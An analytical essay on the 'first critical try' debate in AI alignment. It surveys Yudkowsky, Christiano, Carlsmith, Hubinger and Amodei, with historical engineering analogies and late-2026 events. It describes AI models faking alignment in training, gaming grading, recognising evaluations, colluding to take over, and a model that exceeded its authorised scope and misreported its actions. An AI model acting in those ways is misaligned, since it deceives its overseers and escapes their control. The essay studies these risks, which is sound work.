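Step 4 is an extrapolation, and Yudkowsky expects it to fail. He thinks some problems will not appear in weak systems at all. For example, a capable AI might behave well in training only to keep its developers from changing its goals. He reasons that if this problem arises at a typical point in AI development, about half of the other problems will first appear after it.

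In the 2026 essay he complains that critics keep mistaking his point about having one try for a rejection of experiments. He thinks people can learn a great deal from weak systems and still not learn enough, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't settle whether to trust them with a billion. He wrote in 2022 that people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also doesn't demand a proof of safety, and said he would settle for a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

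One of his examples is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts France began building in 1929. French commanders had learned a lot from the First World War, and the forts would have served them very well in it. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to send troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through before the French could respond effectively, and France fell within weeks. French soldiers fought many separate battles, but France could not go back to 1929 and build the line again.

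The example supports Yudkowsky less than he suggests, because Germany also had only one attempt at the invasion, and it succeeded. Having a single attempt makes a mistake more serious, but it does not show that a mistake is likely. So he also needs to show that alignment is very hard, and he argues this separately, partly from how little anyone understands of what happens inside neural networks.

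### Learning from failures that people survive

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that they can't learn about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano expected them to learn a lot. For instance, they could study deceptive AI in advance, and if they solved that problem, they could study the next. He also saw no reason for a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves.

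Sam Marks, commenting on Christiano's post, made a similar point about deception. An AI may try to deceive people before it is good at deception, which would give people a chance to catch it and adjust their methods. Marks also thought businesses might have to solve some alignment problems to have a product at all, because nobody could use an AI to run a power grid if it kept doing unsafe things.

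Christiano expected companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder, but not the scientific one. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2022, because someone can believe that developers could learn what they need to know from experiments and still doubt that they will run enough experiments in time.

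In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what counts as a critical try. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one, in a sense, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. People have also done very difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the moon, generally by practicing in similar situations where less was at stake. Two months before the landing, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 took a lunar lander to within about nine miles of the moon's surface and came back. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI depends on whether weaker systems can provide this kind of practice.

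He also asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. In his account, it comes when AIs are first able to take over the world if they choose to, and he distinguishes four ways that could happen:

| AIs could take over if … | Could people prevent this situation? |
|---|---|
| one AI tried on its own | Perhaps, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| several AIs worked together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to guard against others, and the guards could join in |
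| many AIs sought power separately at about the same time | Harder still, because they would not need to communicate |
| many AIs sought power separately over a long period | Easier, because people would have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. If they succeed, Yudkowsky's simplest scenario never arises. But Carlsmith suspects that if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over together, and the outcome will then depend on whether they want to.

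Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are much more dismissive in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the question, since they write for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They were replying to a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could. The three see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can see problems and fix them. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched what went wrong and patched it.

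*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the same book, also finds the clean break unproven. But it adds that the book could still be right, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Kraus criticizes the book's story about Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis but whose makers do no real safety testing. Within a year of his review, Claude had helped to prove the hypothesis. Anthropic does test its models, so Kraus was right to find the lack of testing unrealistic.

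### How much carries over?

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that weaker systems teach developers something. They disagree about how much of it will still hold for systems that could be lethal, and small differences in the answer matter a great deal. Suppose that alignment consists of 20 separate problems, and that each solution found on weaker systems has the same chance, c, of working on the first dangerous one. Then

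chance that every solution works = c²⁰

This is 82 percent if c is 0.99, 36 percent if it is 0.95 and 12 percent if it is 0.9. These numbers are invented, but someone who takes experiments seriously enough to think that nine lessons in ten carry over would still expect a disaster if a single failure were enough to cause one. Christiano and Barnett would reject the assumption that a single failure is enough. If people could catch and repair nine out of ten failures before they became fatal, the chance of survival with a c of 0.9 would also be 82 percent.

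Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody has shown there will be a sudden jump in what AI can do, but its failures may get worse suddenly even if its abilities improve gradually. Fermi could count on plenty of warning from his reactor, while the columns of the Quebec Bridge showed signs of trouble only a few weeks before it collapsed. We have no theory of neural networks good enough to predict which case AI will resemble. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is real evidence, but all of it comes from models whose failures people could survive, and Moisseiff had a similarly good record before his Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed.

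Yudkowsky has no such theory either. He gives reasons why the lessons might not carry over and illustrates them with failed projects. His list of failures is no more representative than LeCun's list of successes, and any count should also include the moon landing.

### As hard as a steam engine?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be to show how widely opinions differ. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo program and the P versus NP problem, to impossible. P versus NP is a question in theoretical computer science that had gone unsolved for half a century. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* points out that anyone placing alignment on the scale must first work out how much difficulty each label represents.

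In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the scale to explain why he is still worried even though he thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned. If developers only have to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect, he puts the problem at the steam-engine end and expects them to solve it. But he thinks it could easily be as hard as Apollo, because developers have so far faced only the easy versions. They can judge whether a model misbehaved when they can follow what it did, but they lose that check once models do things too complicated for anyone to follow.

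Hubinger has changed some of his estimates in response to evidence, which supports Christiano's view that people can learn about alignment from weaker systems. In early 2024 he thought there was a 5 to 10 percent chance that learning to predict text would, by itself, produce a catastrophically misaligned model. By late 2025 developers had scaled up this kind of training substantially without seeing that happen, and he lowered the figure to between 1 and 5 percent. He had put the risk higher, at 20 to 25 percent, for training AIs to pursue goals in the world over long periods. An AI that learns to run a business may also learn to gather resources and influence. He didn't think developers had done enough of this training yet to test his estimate for it.

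Hubinger also wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. A year later, people could not understand Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis that way. Programs could check the proof, but no program can similarly check whether an AI is being honest about its plans. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, says developers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman, but in mathematics, at least, they now seem to be.

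In January 2026 another writer replied to Hubinger that even a problem no harder than the steam engine could kill everyone. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam engines had never needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. The writer asks readers to imagine having Cugnot's job in 1765, knowing nothing about brakes or steering, if any serious mistake would be fatal. Developers might likewise align one model, then find that their methods failed on the next. They could have fixed the problem with a little tinkering if they had survived. Or they might know what to do but skip it for fear that a competitor would get there first.

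The history supports the writer. Cornish engineers improved the efficiency of their engines fairly safely, but Americans learned to keep steamboat boilers from bursting only after more than 200 had exploded. The steam engine looks like an easy problem mostly because people could keep trying after they failed. The disagreement is partly about the label, though, since Olah may have meant that alignment would be as easy as the steam engine even after accounting for the lack of second chances.

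Unlike a boiler, an AI model may recognize when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

### Holding a model back

Without an explanation of their models, developers rely largely on tests. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, attributes to safety. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive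 Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than the previous one in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope of what it was authorized to do and whether it reported its actions properly.

This was a real precaution, since it led OpenAI to give up a planned product. It also fits Marks's idea that commerce would force developers to deal with some alignment problems, because few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. But the tests could catch only behavior that somebody had thought to look for. Researchers discovered by accident, for example, that training a model on insecure code could make it hostile. A test can also miss bad behavior if the model recognizes the test and acts differently.

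Shelving a model protects the public only from the dangers of releasing it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra and run it in tests. Yudkowsky argues that the danger begins when developers first run a sufficiently capable AI, even if they never sell it.

Passing a test also means less if developers keep trying until something passes. Suppose an unsound model has a 50 percent chance of passing. If a company makes three unsound versions and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.5³, or 88 percent. Repeated attempts improve a product when each failure shows developers what is wrong with it, but they can also just produce a version whose faults the test doesn't detect. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The release is no evidence that OpenAI kept trying until a flawed version passed, but outsiders would have trouble telling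 whether it had fixed the faults or just found a version that passed.

### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that developers must improve their models less quickly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with principles for legislation. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how carefully people build it and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he also disclosed a delay in training at his own company. He opposes a general pause and instead proposes that:

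- developers of the most advanced models must assess their risks and submit to outside testing
- evaluators work inside the companies
- the government can block risky training
- developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one

Outside testers and resident evaluators could catch problems that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to see. NASA's managers might have benefited from them before the *Challenger* launch. But inspectors also need a good test, and steamboat inspectors had none until an 1852 law required them to fill each boiler with cold water at more than its working pressure. Nobody knows how to run an equivalent test on a superintelligence, because an AI powerful enough to make the test realistic might also be powerful enough to cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

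As a partial substitute, Hubinger suggests that researchers deliberately build models with known faults and test whether their methods detect and correct them. This resembles the Franklin Institute's experiments with boilers in a quarry. Researchers can fail safely and often this way, but they still have to judge whether the results apply to a much more capable AI.

Of these measures, only the power to block training could stop a dangerous model from existing. Officials would have to use it before they could test that model, so they would have to rely on warning signs in earlier models. It would also matter who had the burden of proof. If officials had to show that a training run was dangerous, they would be in the same position as the engineers who could not prove that *Challenger* would fail.

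Waiting 60 to 90 days would give people time to examine a model before it influenced its successor. They would find faults that appear quickly but might miss ones that develop slowly, like the leak in Mars Observer, which developed over eleven months. The wait would also do little good if developers spent it preparing to go faster afterward, or if competitors abroad ignored it.

Critics disagree about who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he doubts that the AI industry should police itself, and he notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November proposals answer part of this objection, because they would give the government power over Anthropic too. David Sacks, an adviser to President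 Trump, objected to them for nearly the opposite reason. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies get rules written to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Both men have reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic would help shape the rules and might benefit if they burdened its rivals more. That is a reason to have somebody else write the rules, but it doesn't show that the tests or the waiting would be useless.

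Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further than Amodei. According to Kraus, they want an international treaty to monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. The treaty would avoid the critical try for as long as it held. Christiano warned in 2022 that an agreement not to build powerful AI would need a kind of international cooperation that has often failed, even when the danger was clear and countries had much less to gain by cheating.
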